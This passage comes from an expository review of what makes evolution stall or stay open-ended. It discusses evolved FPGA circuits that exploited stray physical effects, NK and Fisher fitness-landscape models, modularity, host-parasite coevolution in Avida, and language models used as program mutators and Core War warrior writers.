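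A system without these parts can still produce exploratory novelties for a very long time. Taylor notes that the space of possible forms may be so large that evolution could not visit all the useful ones within the lifetime of the universe. Missing interactions therefore cause strict stagnation only where the space is small or evolution can reach little of it. Elsewhere, the population should keep changing without ever doing a new kind of thing.

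New functions can also come from the way parts fit together. Instructions joined in the right order make an algorithm that none of them contains. Taylor calls such systems non-additive, unlike batteries joined in series, which just make a stronger battery. In Avida, a non-additive system, the logic function EQU evolved from instructions that have no hidden physical properties. A designer who codes 26 instructions has not listed everything that programs made from them can do. The missing-interaction argument is therefore strongest for systems like Echo, where the designer fixed the list of actions, and weaker for systems that evolve programs or neural networks.

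### Circuits that used more than their wiring

If the argument is right, evolution on real hardware should find uses for effects that nobody designed in. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997), Adrian Thompson evolved circuits on a real field-programmable gate array, a chip with a grid of simple logic cells whose functions and connections a computer can rewrite. Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner of the grid, and 1,800 bits described each circuit.

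The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady high voltage for one and a steady low voltage for the other. A clock to time the input would have made this easy, but Thompson didn't provide one. Each cell passes on a signal in less than 5 nanoseconds, tens of thousands of times shorter than one cycle of either tone. The program loaded each of 50 circuits onto the chip, played it ten half-second bursts of tone and scored the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. By generation 3,500, the best circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope except for rare spikes, which disappeared by about generation 4,100.

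To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held cells at constant values and kept every change that did no harm. By this count, the circuit used only 32 of its 100 cells. But holding certain cells constant made the circuit perform worse even though no connected path led from them to the output. The damage was severe for one of these cells, whose output was connected to nothing. Thompson suspected that these cells influenced their neighbours through the shared power wiring or electromagnetic coupling. A simulator that modelled only the chip's logic and wiring would include neither effect, so evolution inside it could not have used them.

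Bird and Layzell also describe circuits that used effects from outside the device. Layzell tried to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator from ten transistors joined by programmable switches. Networks of transistors almost never oscillate by chance, so the score also rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was only noise. Ten of the 20 runs produced true oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. But some circuits did not oscillate stably. They picked up radio waves from computers in the laboratory and amplified them, and the signals stayed steady enough over the 2 milliseconds of sampling to earn a good score.

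The circuit board's metal tracks acted as the aerial. The designers had put them there to carry current between components, but like the fish's jaw bone, the tracks had a second property that nobody had chosen them for. Some circuits also relied on other equipment in the laboratory. Some working oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, circuits failed without the oscilloscope that was measuring them, because they were using it as a path to zero volts.

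Bird and Layzell report two simulations. One included all the stray capacitance they expected to find in the oscillators, but the simulated circuits did not oscillate. The other represented the oscilloscope as a resistor, and the simulated circuit worked. Designers can evidently add an interaction to a simulation once they know about it, but in these experiments evolution used the interactions before the designers knew about them.

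The circuits show that physical evolution uses unplanned effects, but not that evolution stalls without them. Showing that would require comparing two set-ups that differ in the interactions they allow.

### A bridge that could not change its supports

Pablo Funes came close to such a comparison while evolving structures from simulated toy bricks for the thesis *Evolution of Complexity in Real-World Domains* (2001). One task was to build a long bridge. The populations evolved a beam that stuck out into empty space, with other bricks as a counterbalance. The section *Exaptations, or 'change of function'* describes what happened to the counterbalance in two versions of the simulator.

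In the more realistic version, a joint between two bricks could carry load in either direction, and the program searched for a way to bring all the weight safely to the ground. Adding a brick under the counterbalance could then turn the counterbalance into a support, because part of the beam's weight could flow through it and the new brick to the ground.

Searching through all the possible paths takes time, so Funes wrote a second version in which the genotype encoded the path as well as the position of each brick. A joint could now carry load in only one direction. The counterbalancing bricks pressed down on the beam, but to support it they would have had to carry load the other way. That change required a chain of four mutations, during which the structure would collapse because nothing would hold up the long beam. In the run that Funes describes, the bridge never evolved a base.

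For illustration, if each of the four mutations occurred independently in one offspring out of 1,000, all four would occur together in one out of a trillion, while the realistic version needs only one well-placed brick.

In the realistic version, a brick's use followed from general rules of mechanics and from its position, and a new neighbour could change that use. In the faster version, the genotype specified each brick together with its use. Both versions are simulations, so the contrast can't be between a computer and the physical world. The contrast fits Taylor's view that simulated physical worlds offer more of these opportunities than other computer models.

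The evidence comes from a single run and supports a slightly different claim from the one in the four steps. A supported bridge was still possible in the faster simulator, since a genotype with all four mutations would have described one, but mutation now had to supply something that the mechanics had previously produced automatically. A missing interaction can therefore be mistaken for a lack of variation.

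### Tasks that come to an end

Many populations stall simply because they have finished the task. Taylor points out that when individuals do not affect each other and the test never changes, the population will climb to a local optimum and stay there. Better ways of producing variation may move it off a local optimum, but it still stops once every individual has the best possible score, and it will adapt further only if what selection favours changes.

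This happened with Thompson's circuits, even though they had plenty of unplanned interactions. After the last spikes disappeared, the population evolved for roughly another 1,000 generations with no visible change in its best circuit's behaviour. Thompson then loaded the final population onto a different region of the same chip, where the cells had slightly different electrical properties. The previous best circuit scored about 7% lower there, but another member of the population was already within 0.1% of a perfect score, and evolution restored perfect performance within 100 generations. The population could still vary and use the physics of the silicon, but it had stopped improving on the old region because there was nothing left to improve there.

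Evolution experiments with RNA are stronger evidence that rich physics is not enough. Taylor discusses experiments by Leslie Orgel in which RNA molecules evolved in test tubes, copied by a viral enzyme. The molecules had every property that chemistry gives to RNA. But according to the biologist John Maynard Smith, almost regardless of the starting point, they ended up as a small molecule about 200 bases long that the enzyme could copy especially fast. Other properties may have been available, but little besides rapid copying gave a molecule an advantage in the test tube. Parts with many properties make new functions possible, but those functions won't evolve unless the environment favors them.

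### Mutations that keep returning to old forms

A population also stalls if its mutations stop producing anything new. This is a practical concern because many recent systems use language models to rewrite programs instead of mutating them at random. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) removed selection to study mutation alone. They gave a language model a short program for steering an agent around a grid and asked it to produce a variant. They then fed every valid variant back to the model until they had a chain of 300 mutations.

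They counted how many different programs and how many different *skeletons* each chain produced. A skeleton keeps a program's control structure but replaces the details with general labels, so "turn left" and "move forward" both become "action".

Gurkan and colleagues used 50 differently worded instructions and three starting programs to produce 150 chains with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The median chain contained about 10 skeletons, and 87% of chains contained fewer than 20. Many chains ended up alternating between a few programs. A standard random method, which replaces one branch of a program with a newly generated one, produced about 270 different programs and 143 skeletons per chain, so the programming language allowed far more forms than the model was exploring.

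The wording of the instruction made a large difference. In repeated runs, "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications" produced an average of 140 skeletons, close to the random method, while "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" produced only 1.7. Gurkan and colleagues found it hard to predict from the wording which instructions would keep a chain exploring.

The choice of model also mattered. In a comparison of seven models, Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs with a single skeleton, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301 programs and 225 skeletons. The two models tested both with and without reasoning explored more with it. Each model ran only once per instruction, so the ranking is uncertain, but language models clearly don't have to keep repeating old forms.

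The chains had no selection, so they can't show that an evolving population would stall. Selection might discard the repeated forms and push the model towards others, but Gurkan and colleagues don't settle whether it would. They also compared only what the programs looked like. Programs with the same skeleton can behave very differently, and an agent may need only one direction changed from left to right.

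Low diversity in a population is weaker evidence of this problem than it may seem. Thompson's 50 circuits had become genetically similar before their scores began to rise, and they went on to solve the task. They needed new mutants that sometimes did better than their parents. A varied population would be worse off if its mutations only produced copies of existing forms.

### Chromaria and the openings that organisms make

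In nature, organisms also create opportunities for each other. Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, give the example of giraffes, which could not have evolved before there were trees. They propose four conditions that open-ended evolution needs:

- Individuals must meet a minimal criterion before they can reproduce, and it must not be trivial.
- New individuals must create new ways of meeting that criterion.
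- Individuals must decide for themselves where and how they interact with the world.
- Nothing in the system may put a ceiling on how large or complex individuals can become.

To test the second condition, Soros and Stanley built a simulated world called Chromaria. Its creatures are coloured shapes that start in the middle of a white field with a coloured border. A neural network controls each creature's movement based on the colours around its front end. Each creature gets one attempt to "plant" itself, which succeeds if the colours of the ground are close enough to its own. A planted creature stays in place permanently and later reproduces. Chromaria has no fitness score, and successful planters take turns as parents regardless of how closely their colours matched the ground.

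Planted creatures become part of the ground, so a creature with a new colour gives later creatures a new place to plant. In the control runs, Soros and Stanley prevented creatures from sensing each other, so they could plant only on the original border and background. Each version ran five times in each of two worlds, for 50,000 reproductions. Creatures spread out and diversified in the standard runs but not in the control runs. The variance in their paths was also higher in the standard runs, by a factor of about 3.4 in one world and 2.5 in the other.

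This is good evidence that creatures in Chromaria need to affect each other, but it fits two explanations equally well. The control populations may have stalled because they had no new places to plant, or because their traits could not interact. The control removed the new planting places by cutting the link between one creature's colour and another's behaviour, so a creature could still evolve an unusual colour, but that colour no longer affected other creatures. A third version, in which creatures still can't sense each other but the experimenters paint new patches on the ground, would help to separate the two explanations. If the creatures diversified there, new planting places would be enough, even when other creatures did not create them.

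In *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* (2016), Soros, Cheney and Stanley kept the interactions and varied how closely a creature's colours had to match the ground for it to reproduce. They compared thresholds of 95%, 87.5% and 75% with a version that let every creature reproduce. Each run lasted 350,000 reproductions. To measure variety, they divided the possible colour mixtures into 216 bins and counted how many the breeding population ever occupied.

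With a 95% threshold, the populations reached an average of 51 of the 216 bins, and the world changed little. They reached 178.5 at 87.5% and all 216 at 75%. Planting success rose steadily in every version that had a threshold, so creatures kept getting better at meeting the criterion even where few new colours appeared.

The version without a criterion stagnated for the opposite reason. It also filled all 216 bins, so it had plenty of variation. But creatures that never planted had as many offspring as those that did, and mutations gradually destroyed the ability to plant. Eventually no creature even tried, and the visible world stopped changing.

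These runs are evidence against lack of interaction as a general explanation for stagnation. Creatures could sense and plant on each other at every threshold, but evolution still stalled under the strictest criterion and when there was none. How stagnant a population looks also depends heavily on the measure. By colour alone, the population without a criterion was among the most varied, although it had lost the one behaviour that made its colours matter.

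### Observations that would separate the causes

All of these populations could produce the same flat graph. To find out why one has stalled, researchers have to change one thing at a time and see whether adaptation starts again.

| Possible cause | What the stalled population should look like | What should restart adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Finished task | The best individuals score at or near the maximum | A different or harder task in the same world |
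| Too little variation | Mutations mostly repeat old forms, but a better design spreads if someone adds it by hand | Another source of mutations |
| No new openings | New forms arise, but the ways of reproducing stay the same | New openings that the experimenters supply, without new kinds of interaction |
| Missing interaction | By-products keep arising, but removing them makes no difference, even on new tasks | A new rule that lets existing traits affect something else |

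Thompson's move to another part of the chip was in effect the first of these tests, with a clear result. The mutation chains of Gurkan and colleagues cover part of the second, but someone would still have to add a better program by hand and let selection act on it. The same test would help with Funes's bridge. If a hand-built bridge with a base stood up in the faster simulator and took over the population, that would show that the simulator could represent the solution but mutation had failed to reach it. If no genotype could describe such a bridge, the interaction would be missing.

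Adding a new interaction is the hardest test to interpret, because it usually also changes the task. Suppose the walking robots have stopped improving, and the designers give their weightless heads a realistic weight. The robots will probably stumble at first and then adapt, but that improvement could be just recovery from the added weight.

A better experiment would start with two stalled populations of equally fast robots. In one, the robots nod; in the other, the designers have locked their necks. The designers would then unlock the necks, give every robot the same new head and sensor, and put hurdles on the track. If inert by-products are raw material, the nodding population should evolve a way of using the sensor sooner or more often. Tracing its ancestry, as Lenski and colleagues did for EQU, could confirm that the old nod became part of the new behaviour. None of the experiments above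 held the task, the supply of mutations and the openings constant while changing only which traits could interact, though the two versions of Funes's simulator came closest.

A negative result from any of these tests is weak evidence, because a population can have several problems at once. If its mutations keep producing the same few programs and its world also lacks the interaction that a new function needs, fixing either problem alone may change nothing. Researchers would have to try the changes in combination and run each experiment long enough to rule out that the population was searching slowly and would have left the plateau without them.

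## When interaction between traits slows evolution

A population can also stall because its traits affect each other too much. Suppose the generator behind the robots' walking and nodding also drives a tail that keeps them balanced. A mutation that speeds up the legs also speeds up the tail, and a robot falls over if its tail swings too fast. Faster robots may be possible, but producing one would take a change to the generator and a matching change to the tail in the same offspring.

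### The NK model

Stuart Kauffman and colleagues introduced the NK model in the late 1980s to study landscapes with an adjustable amount of interaction. Chen and Tang (2025), in *On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model*, describe the standard version. A genome has N genes, each with the value 0 or 1. Each gene makes a contribution to fitness that depends on its own value and on the values of K other genes:

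Fitness = f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N

With K = 2, for instance, the first gene's contribution depends on three genes, so f₁ has 2³ = 8 possible values, one for each combination. The model draws these values at random. According to *On Sexual Selection* (2021), this reflects the assumption that interactions within a genome are too complex to model more specifically.

A genome is a *local peak* if changing any single gene lowers its fitness. When K = 0, the better value of each gene doesn't depend on the other genes, so a population can improve its genes one at a time in any order, and there is only one peak. When K = N − 1, changing one gene changes every gene's contribution, so a genome's fitness is unrelated to its neighbours' fitness. A genome is a peak if its fitness is the highest of N + 1 random values, its own and those of its N neighbours, which has probability 1/(N + 1). The expected number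 of peaks among the 2^N genomes is therefore 2^N/(N + 1), as *Local Optima Networks* (2014) states. For N = 10, this is 1,024/11, or about 93.

The smallest case with interaction has two genes that depend on each other (N = 2, K = 1). In this invented example, one gene sets a robot's leg length and the other its rhythm:

| Legs | Rhythm | Leg gene's contribution | Rhythm gene's contribution | Fitness |
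|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Quick | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Short | Slow | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Long | Quick | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Long | Slow | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.7 |

A population with short legs and a quick rhythm has a fitness of 1.2. Longer legs alone would lower this to 0.4, and a slower rhythm alone would lower it to 0.7. Both changes together would raise it to 1.7, but selection removes mutants with only one of them, so the population stays at 1.2 unless both mutations occur in the same offspring. A population that started with long legs and a quick rhythm could improve through either shorter legs or a slower rhythm, and whichever mutation spread first would determine which peak it reached.

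A population can sometimes escape this trap, because a slow, short-legged robot might have a long-legged offspring before selection removes the parent. In Avida, similarly, the program that had lost the ability to compute NAND produced the first program to compute EQU.

### Higher peaks that are harder to reach

Interaction also changes the height of the peaks. Suppose the contributions come from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With K = 0, each gene can take the better of two random values, so the single peak averages 0.56 per gene. Chen and Tang proved that when K is any fixed fraction of N, the best genome's fitness approaches 1.18 per gene as genomes get longer, which is about twice as high.

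However, a population is unlikely to find that genome. With N = 100 and K = 99, a peak only has to be the best of 101 unrelated values, and the average peak reaches about 0.25 per gene, less than half of what a population would reach without interaction. Moderate interaction can lead to higher fitness than either extreme. *On Sexual Selection* reports that as K rises from 0 towards 8, simulated landscapes gain more peaks at higher fitness levels.

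Chen and Tang also studied whether a population could move from one near-best genome to another without losing much fitness on the way. When K is a fixed fraction of N, vast numbers of near-best genomes differ from each other in about half of their genes. As the required fitness approaches the maximum, moving between two of them without falling below it would mean changing about half of the genome in a single generation, which is biologically implausible. If the fraction is small enough, though, populations can probably move around at a given lower level of fitness.

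Deep valleys between fitness peaks can also lead selection to reduce the supply of mutations. In *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) found that Avida populations with fixed mutation rates reached the highest fitness after about 15,000 generations when the rate was about 4.6 mutations per genome per generation. When each program's mutation rate could evolve, the rates ended far below that level, whether they had started above or below it, and final fitness was orders of magnitude lower than with the best fixed rate.

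Most mutations do immediate harm, while the rare useful ones help only later. In direct contests, programs that never mutated drove out otherwise identical programs with the best mutation rate in all 50 runs, within 40 generations. A simpler landscape, with a fitness valley of adjustable width, was used to test whether valleys were responsible. With no valley or a narrow one, populations evolved nearly the best rate. As the valley widened, the best rate rose but the evolved rate fell. A population on a rugged landscape can therefore end up with too few mutations to escape its fitness peak.

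### Fisher's model and the cost of complexity

The NK model links genes directly to fitness, without traits in between, while Ronald Fisher's geometric model, from 1930, starts with the traits. It represents an organism as a point in a space with one dimension for each of the organism's n traits. One point is the best combination of traits, and fitness falls with distance from it. A mutation is a step in a random direction, so it changes every trait at once, usually by different amounts.

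A mutation is beneficial if it ends closer to the optimum than it started. With many traits, almost all directions are nearly perpendicular to the direction of the optimum, and a perpendicular step leads farther away. For large n, the probability that a mutation is beneficial is approximately

P = 1 − Φ(r√n / 2d)

Here r is the length of the step, d is the distance to the optimum, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If the step is one fifth of the distance to the optimum, a mutation has about a 38% chance of being beneficial with 10 traits, 16% with 100, and less than 0.1% with 1,000.

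Fisher concluded that complex adaptations have to rely on small mutations because shorter steps are more likely to be beneficial, as Hwang, Park and Krug (2016) explain in *Genotypic complexity of Fisher's geometric model*. They also connect the model to rugged landscapes. The space of traits has only one optimum, but the number of peaks among genomes grows exponentially with genome length. Two mutations that each bring an organism closer to the optimum may overshoot it together, so each can become harmful once the other is present.

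In 2000, the biologist Allen Orr calculated how the number of traits, n, affects the speed of adaptation. Small mutations are more likely to be beneficial than large ones, but each brings only a small gain and often disappears by chance before it can spread. Orr found that the rate of adaptation falls at least as fast as 1/n, according to *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (2012). An organism with twice as many traits would adapt at most half as fast, all else being equal. Orr called this the *cost of complexity*.

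### How many traits a mutation affects

Orr assumed that every mutation affects every trait. Measurements reviewed in *Patterns and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy* (Zhang, 2023) suggest otherwise. In yeast, deleting a gene changed a median of 7 out of 279 measured features of cell shape. In mice, 120 regions of the genome affected a median of 6 out of 70 skeletal traits. Most genes affected only a few traits, though a few genes affected many.

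Limited pleiotropy alone doesn't eliminate the cost. If each mutation affects the same proportion of traits in simple and complex organisms, Orr's formula still predicts that complex organisms adapt more slowly, although the difference is smaller. The cost also depends on the size of a mutation's effects, which Zhang describes with the equation T = anᵇ, where T is the total size of the effects, n is here the number of traits the mutation affects, and a and b are constants. In Orr's calculation, b = 0, so a mutation that affects more traits changes each one less. When b = 0.5, a mutation changes each trait by the same amount however many others it affects.

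Researchers have estimated b at about 0.60 for yeast cell shape and 0.72 for a set of traits in the plant *Arabidopsis*. When b exceeds 0.5, the model predicts that adaptation is fastest at an intermediate n. In the *Arabidopsis* study, genetic variants with intermediate pleiotropy did show the strongest signs of positive selection.

These estimates of b may be too high. Experiments miss small effects, so they are more likely to detect effects on many traits when a mutation is strong. Even if every mutation affected all traits, strong mutations would appear to affect more traits and to change each of them more. Missed effects can also make pleiotropy look more limited than it is. Zhang calculates that selection in a large population can act on a trait change of only 0.001%, which almost no experiment could detect.

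Other evidence also counts against the idea that pleiotropy simply slows adaptation. *The genetic architecture of repeated local adaptation to climate* reports that genes with repeated roles in the adaptation of distantly related plants tend to be more pleiotropic. *Pleiotropy increases parallel selection signatures during adaptation from standing genetic variation* finds a similar but modest correlation, at most 0.26, across 1,775 genes. Both studies used indirect measures of pleiotropy, such as how many tissues a gene is active in. They show that genes with broad effects often take part in adaptation, but not that those effects made adaptation faster.

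### How modules help

A system is *modular* if its parts form groups with many interactions inside each group and few between groups. In the NK model, ten genes might form two separate blocks of five, with every gene in a block depending on the other four. Each block then has 2⁵/6, or about 5.3, expected peaks. Any peak of one block can combine with any peak of the other, so the whole genome has about 28 expected peaks instead of 93. With five blocks of two genes, the number falls to about 4.

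Most of this gain comes from reducing K. Separate blocks aren't necessarily smoother than other sparse wirings with the same K. By the calculations in *Evolutionary accessibility of modular fitness landscapes* (2013), at K = 1 each additional gene multiplies the expected number of peaks by about 1.15 if the genes form separate pairs, and by as little as 1.11 if each gene depends on the next one along the genome.

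Modules also have mixed effects in Fisher's model. Welch and Waxman restricted each mutation to one group of traits, but the rate of adaptation still fell as 1/n, where n is the number of traits. *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* explains that modules speed up adaptation when only one trait is far from its best value, but may slow it down when all traits are equally far off, because a mutation with broad effects can then improve many traits at once.

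### Evolving modules

Modules make later adaptation easier, but selection acts on present performance, so it isn't obvious why they would evolve. In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon tested whether changing goals could produce them. They evolved logic circuits while switching the goal every 20 generations between (x XOR y) AND (z XOR w) and (x XOR y) OR (z XOR w). A circuit with a separate module for each XOR can adapt to the switch by changing only the part that combines their outputs.

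The circuits evolved under switching goals were modular and adapted to new goals faster than the non-modular circuits evolved under a constant goal. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) reproduced both effects with a simple mathematical model in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*. But this explanation requires goals that keep changing while their subproblems stay the same. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) note in *The evolutionary origins of modularity* that nobody knows how many natural environments change in this way, or whether they change fast enough.

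They tested a different explanation, that modules arise because connections use up resources. Their neural networks received eight pixels as input, four on the left and four on the right, and had to detect whether both halves contained one of certain patterns. Each population had 1,000 networks and evolved for 25,000 generations with a constant goal. In 50 runs, selection was based only on the percentage of correct answers. In another 50, it also favoured shorter connections, but applied this criterion only 25% of the time.

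The researchers measured modularity with Q, a standard measure that divides a network into groups and compares the number of connections within them to the number expected in a random network. The median Q was 0.42 with the connection cost and 0.18 without it. The left and right inputs ended up in different modules in 56% of the runs with the cost and in none of the runs without it. The networks with the cost also performed better, with a perfect median score compared with 98% for the rest.

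Several control experiments suggest that the connection cost was the cause. A second objective that rewarded random numbers did not produce the same improvement, so adding an objective wasn't enough. Making mutations ten times as likely to remove connections as to add them did not produce modular networks either. A cost based on the number of connections gave similar results to the original cost, which was based on their length. Modularity rose even on a task that can't be divided into separate parts, although by less.

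Clune, Mouret and Lipson then took networks with perfect scores and changed the goal to reporting a pattern on *either* side. The networks that had evolved with a connection cost needed a median of 3 generations to adapt, compared with 65 for the others. When the goal changed in the opposite direction, the medians were 12 and 222.5 generations.

The modules were a by-product of selection that penalized connections, and they helped with later adaptation. How much they helped is less certain, because each population kept the same rule for penalizing connections after the goal changed. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of existing modules from the continuing effect of the penalty. The new goal also had the same left and right subproblems as the old one, so it suited the modules. Altenberg (2005), in *Modularity in Evolution*, argues that modularity has no advantage in itself.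 On this view, the changes that mutations produce have to match the changes that selection favours, and modules may only make this easier.

### Protection and reuse

Modules may also prevent useful accidents. If separate generators had driven the robots' legs and necks, designers could have changed the gait without disturbing the head. But the fast walkers would never have started nodding, and evolution could not have turned the nod into a sweep when the hurdles appeared. The by-products of a completely isolated module cannot affect anything else, much as in a simulation that leaves out interactions.

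Evolution can still reuse a whole module. Kashtan and Alon's circuits, for example, could keep their XOR modules and combine the outputs differently. But isolation blocks new functions that begin with an unplanned effect of one part on another. The duplication of structures that Taylor describes might avoid the trade-off, because a trait could be connected to others when its new function begins and become separate later.

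Some theory suggests that pleiotropy can help even without new functions. Pavlicev and Hansen (2011), in *Genotype-Phenotype Maps Maximizing Evolvability*, compared how much variation different arrangements of genes make available to selection. Suppose one gene affects only a robot's speed and another only its nodding. If both effects and both genes' variances equal 1, each trait has a variance of 1 and their covariance is zero. Now suppose the first gene raises both traits by 1, while the second raises speed by 1 and lowers nodding by 1. Each trait's variance doubles, but the covariance is still zero because the two genes' contributions cancel. The same selection for speed would produce twice the response, with no change in average nodding.

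This advantage exists only if genes that affect more traits keep their full effect on each one. If a gene's total effect is fixed, the two arrangements perform equally well. The estimates of b above 0.5, to the extent that they are reliable, favour the assumption that genes keep their full effect. Pavlicev and Hansen find that when a balance between mutation and selection determines the variation, either highly modular or highly pleiotropic arrangements can be best, depending on the mutation rate and on how strongly selection holds each trait in place. Their analysis doesn't support a general rule that an intermediate amount of pleiotropy is best, and it covers only variation in existing traits.

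The evidence for an intermediate optimum also concerns different quantities. In the NK model, the quantity is the number of genes that influence each fitness contribution, while in the extension of Orr's model and the *Arabidopsis* study, it is the number of traits a mutation affects. Neither quantity is the strength of the connections between modules, and none of these results measures how often a by-product becomes a new function. Modules don't seem to be necessary for innovation. In the gene-network simulations of *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, innovations arose although modularity did not increase under any combination of settings.

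A set of modules with a few connections between them is plausibly the best arrangement for producing new functions, but this is still a conjecture. In *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems*, De Domenico (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that sparse networks with modules inside larger modules balance the resources needed to maintain connections against the benefits, and help organisms evolve. This argument doesn't establish how many connections would be best. If Altenberg is right, the best number also depends on which changes selection will favour later, so it may differ between tasks.

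The walking robots could test this directly. Designers could give the legs and neck separate rhythm generators and vary the strength of the link between them from none to complete. At each level, they would evolve populations for speed, measure how much speed the robots lose to random mutations, and then add the hurdles. There would be a trade-off if stronger links made speed more vulnerable to mutations but helped populations evolve a way to use the head sensor sooner. Evidence for an intermediate optimum would also require some intermediate link strength to outperform both extremes in repeated runs, on the hurdles and at least one other new task.

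## What competing populations produce in each other

Traits can also interact across populations. The blue robots evolved to brace themselves only because the reds had evolved to shove. Designers who breed two competing populations set the rules for how they interact, but each population then determines much of the other's task. Two experiments studied what populations acquire this way. One added parasites to Avida, and the other had a language model write programs that fight their predecessors.

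### Parasites in Avida

In the experiment where the logic function EQU evolved, harder functions earned larger rewards. In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, Luis Zaman and colleagues (2014) instead rewarded all nine logic functions equally. Their digital organisms, the hosts, got the resources they needed to reproduce by performing any of these functions. All hosts started with NOT, one of the two simplest. A host that performed EQU gained nothing extra and might even reproduce more slowly.

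In half of the runs, the researchers added parasites, which are programs that copy themselves using a host's processor time. A parasite could infect a host if both performed at least one of the same functions, even with completely different code. The parasite then took 80% of the host's processor cycles. The function a host used to obtain resources therefore also exposed it to infection. If a mutation replaced a host's NOT function with another, the host was safe until parasites acquired the new function too.

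Each treatment had 50 runs, which lasted about 8,000 host generations at the ancestor's rate of reproduction. EQU evolved in 17 of the 50 host populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without. Zaman and colleagues measured a host's complexity as the minimum number of *nand* operations needed to perform its hardest function. When they removed the parasites halfway through a run, average complexity fell, but it stayed above the level in populations that had never met parasites.

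Simpler functions earned rewards in both treatments, so hosts without parasites could also have evolved EQU in small steps. But selection did not favor those steps, because NOT was rewarded just as well. Parasites made it dangerous to perform the simple functions, so selection favored hosts that evolved more complex ones.

### Why hosts did not go round in circles

Avida's infection rule excludes the obvious explanation, an arms race in which harder functions protect against weaker parasites. A parasite that performs NOT infects a NOT host just as easily as a parasite that performs EQU infects an EQU host. The first new function to appear was usually NAND, which is no harder than NOT. Under this rule, hosts and parasites could have alternated between two easy functions forever.

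Zaman and colleagues argue that the parasites had a kind of memory. A parasite that performs more functions can infect more kinds of host, and parasites often evolved to perform four or five. Most hosts performed only one, since each extra function would have exposed them to more parasites. When hosts gave up NOT, many parasites could still perform it, so hosts that returned to NOT would still have been infected. The functions that few parasites could perform were mostly hard ones.

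The researchers also ran the experiment from the opposite starting point, with hosts and parasites that performed only EQU. Average complexity fell quickly as hosts escaped the parasites by switching to simpler functions, which suggests that parasites do not select for complexity itself. Once the hosts had used up the easy escapes, average complexity settled at about the same level as in the original runs, again higher than without parasites.

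Three controls weakened the parasites in different ways:

- **Challenge.** The researchers picked one host mutant that resisted the current parasite, then one parasite mutant that could infect that host, and repeated this for 50 rounds. A parasite faced one host at a time and gained little by keeping old functions.
- **Frozen parasites.** Every newborn parasite received a genotype drawn at random from the parasites alive halfway through an earlier run, so the parasite population stayed varied but could not evolve.
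- **Replayed parasites.** The parasite genotypes changed over time as they had in an earlier run, whatever the present hosts did.

In the challenge control, hosts became no more complex than hosts without parasites, so a long series of adaptations and counter-adaptations was not enough to increase complexity. This fits the memory explanation, although the design also removed the variety within each population. Frozen and replayed parasites raised host complexity above the level without parasites, but by less than parasites that could respond.

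In the replay experiment, hosts drove the parasites extinct in 30 of the 50 runs, compared with 12 in the original experiment, so part of the shortfall may come from the absence of parasites late in those runs. Frozen parasites died out in only three of 49 runs, which makes those runs better evidence that a varied but fixed set of opponents achieves less than one that adapts.

### Hosts that could switch functions

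At the end of each run, Zaman and colleagues took the most common host genotype and tested every possible change to a single instruction. They counted the mutations that switched the host from one function to another without changing how many it performed. Such mutations were more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites. Those hosts also tended to perform harder functions, which might have explained the difference, so they also compared pairs of hosts that performed exactly the same functions. In these pairs, function-switching mutations were rarer in both groups, but the hosts that had evolved with parasites still had more of them.

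The stated criterion in this experiment was performing any function at all. In practice, selection also depended on the parasites. It directly favoured hosts whose function few parasites shared, and parasites with many functions. EQU had a direct advantage while few parasites could perform it, but its difficulty was incidental. Selection favoured complexity only indirectly, because the functions that remained safe from parasites were mostly hard.

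Selection for the ability to switch functions by mutation was even more indirect. The ability gave a host no extra offspring, but it let some of the host's descendants escape the parasites with a single mutation, which made the lineage more likely to survive. Zaman and colleagues call this *second-order selection*, and it would make the hosts' greater evolvability a side effect of living with parasites. They infer it from the difference between the treatments and did not trace individual lineages that survived because of a switch.

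The hosts' family trees show that old lineages persisted when parasites were present. The most recent common ancestor of the hosts alive at the end typically lived 3% of the way through a run with parasites, compared with 70% in a run without them, where a single successful lineage had replaced the others. The variety of hosts also helps to explain the parasites' memory, since a parasite benefits from keeping many functions when several kinds of host live side by side.

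### Programs that fight their predecessors

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) studied competition in Core War, a 1984 programming game. Two or more programs, called warriors, share the memory of a simulated computer, and each tries to be the last one running. The memory is a ring of 8,000 cells with no distinction between code and data, so a warrior can overwrite a rival's code with an instruction that stops any process that runs it. Some warriors scatter such instructions through the memory, while others copy themselves to many places or search for the enemy before attacking.

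The algorithm has three steps:

1. Start with one warrior, w₀.
2. In round t, evolve a new warrior, wₜ, to score as high as possible in battles that include all the earlier warriors, w₀ to wₜ₋₁.
3. Add wₜ to the opponents, leave the older ones unchanged and start the next round.

A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, writes new warriors and modifies existing ones. Within each round, the program sorts warriors into bins by how many processes they start and how much memory they use, then keeps the best warrior in each bin. This protects unusual designs from stronger ones of a different kind. Results were noticeably worse when the researchers put all the warriors into one bin.

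A battle with N warriors distributes N points evenly over its duration, and at each moment the surviving warriors share the points equally. If one of two warriors dies halfway through, both earn 0.5 in the first half and the survivor earns another 1 in the second, for a final score of 1.5 to 0.5. Warriors score more by lasting longer and by eliminating rivals early.

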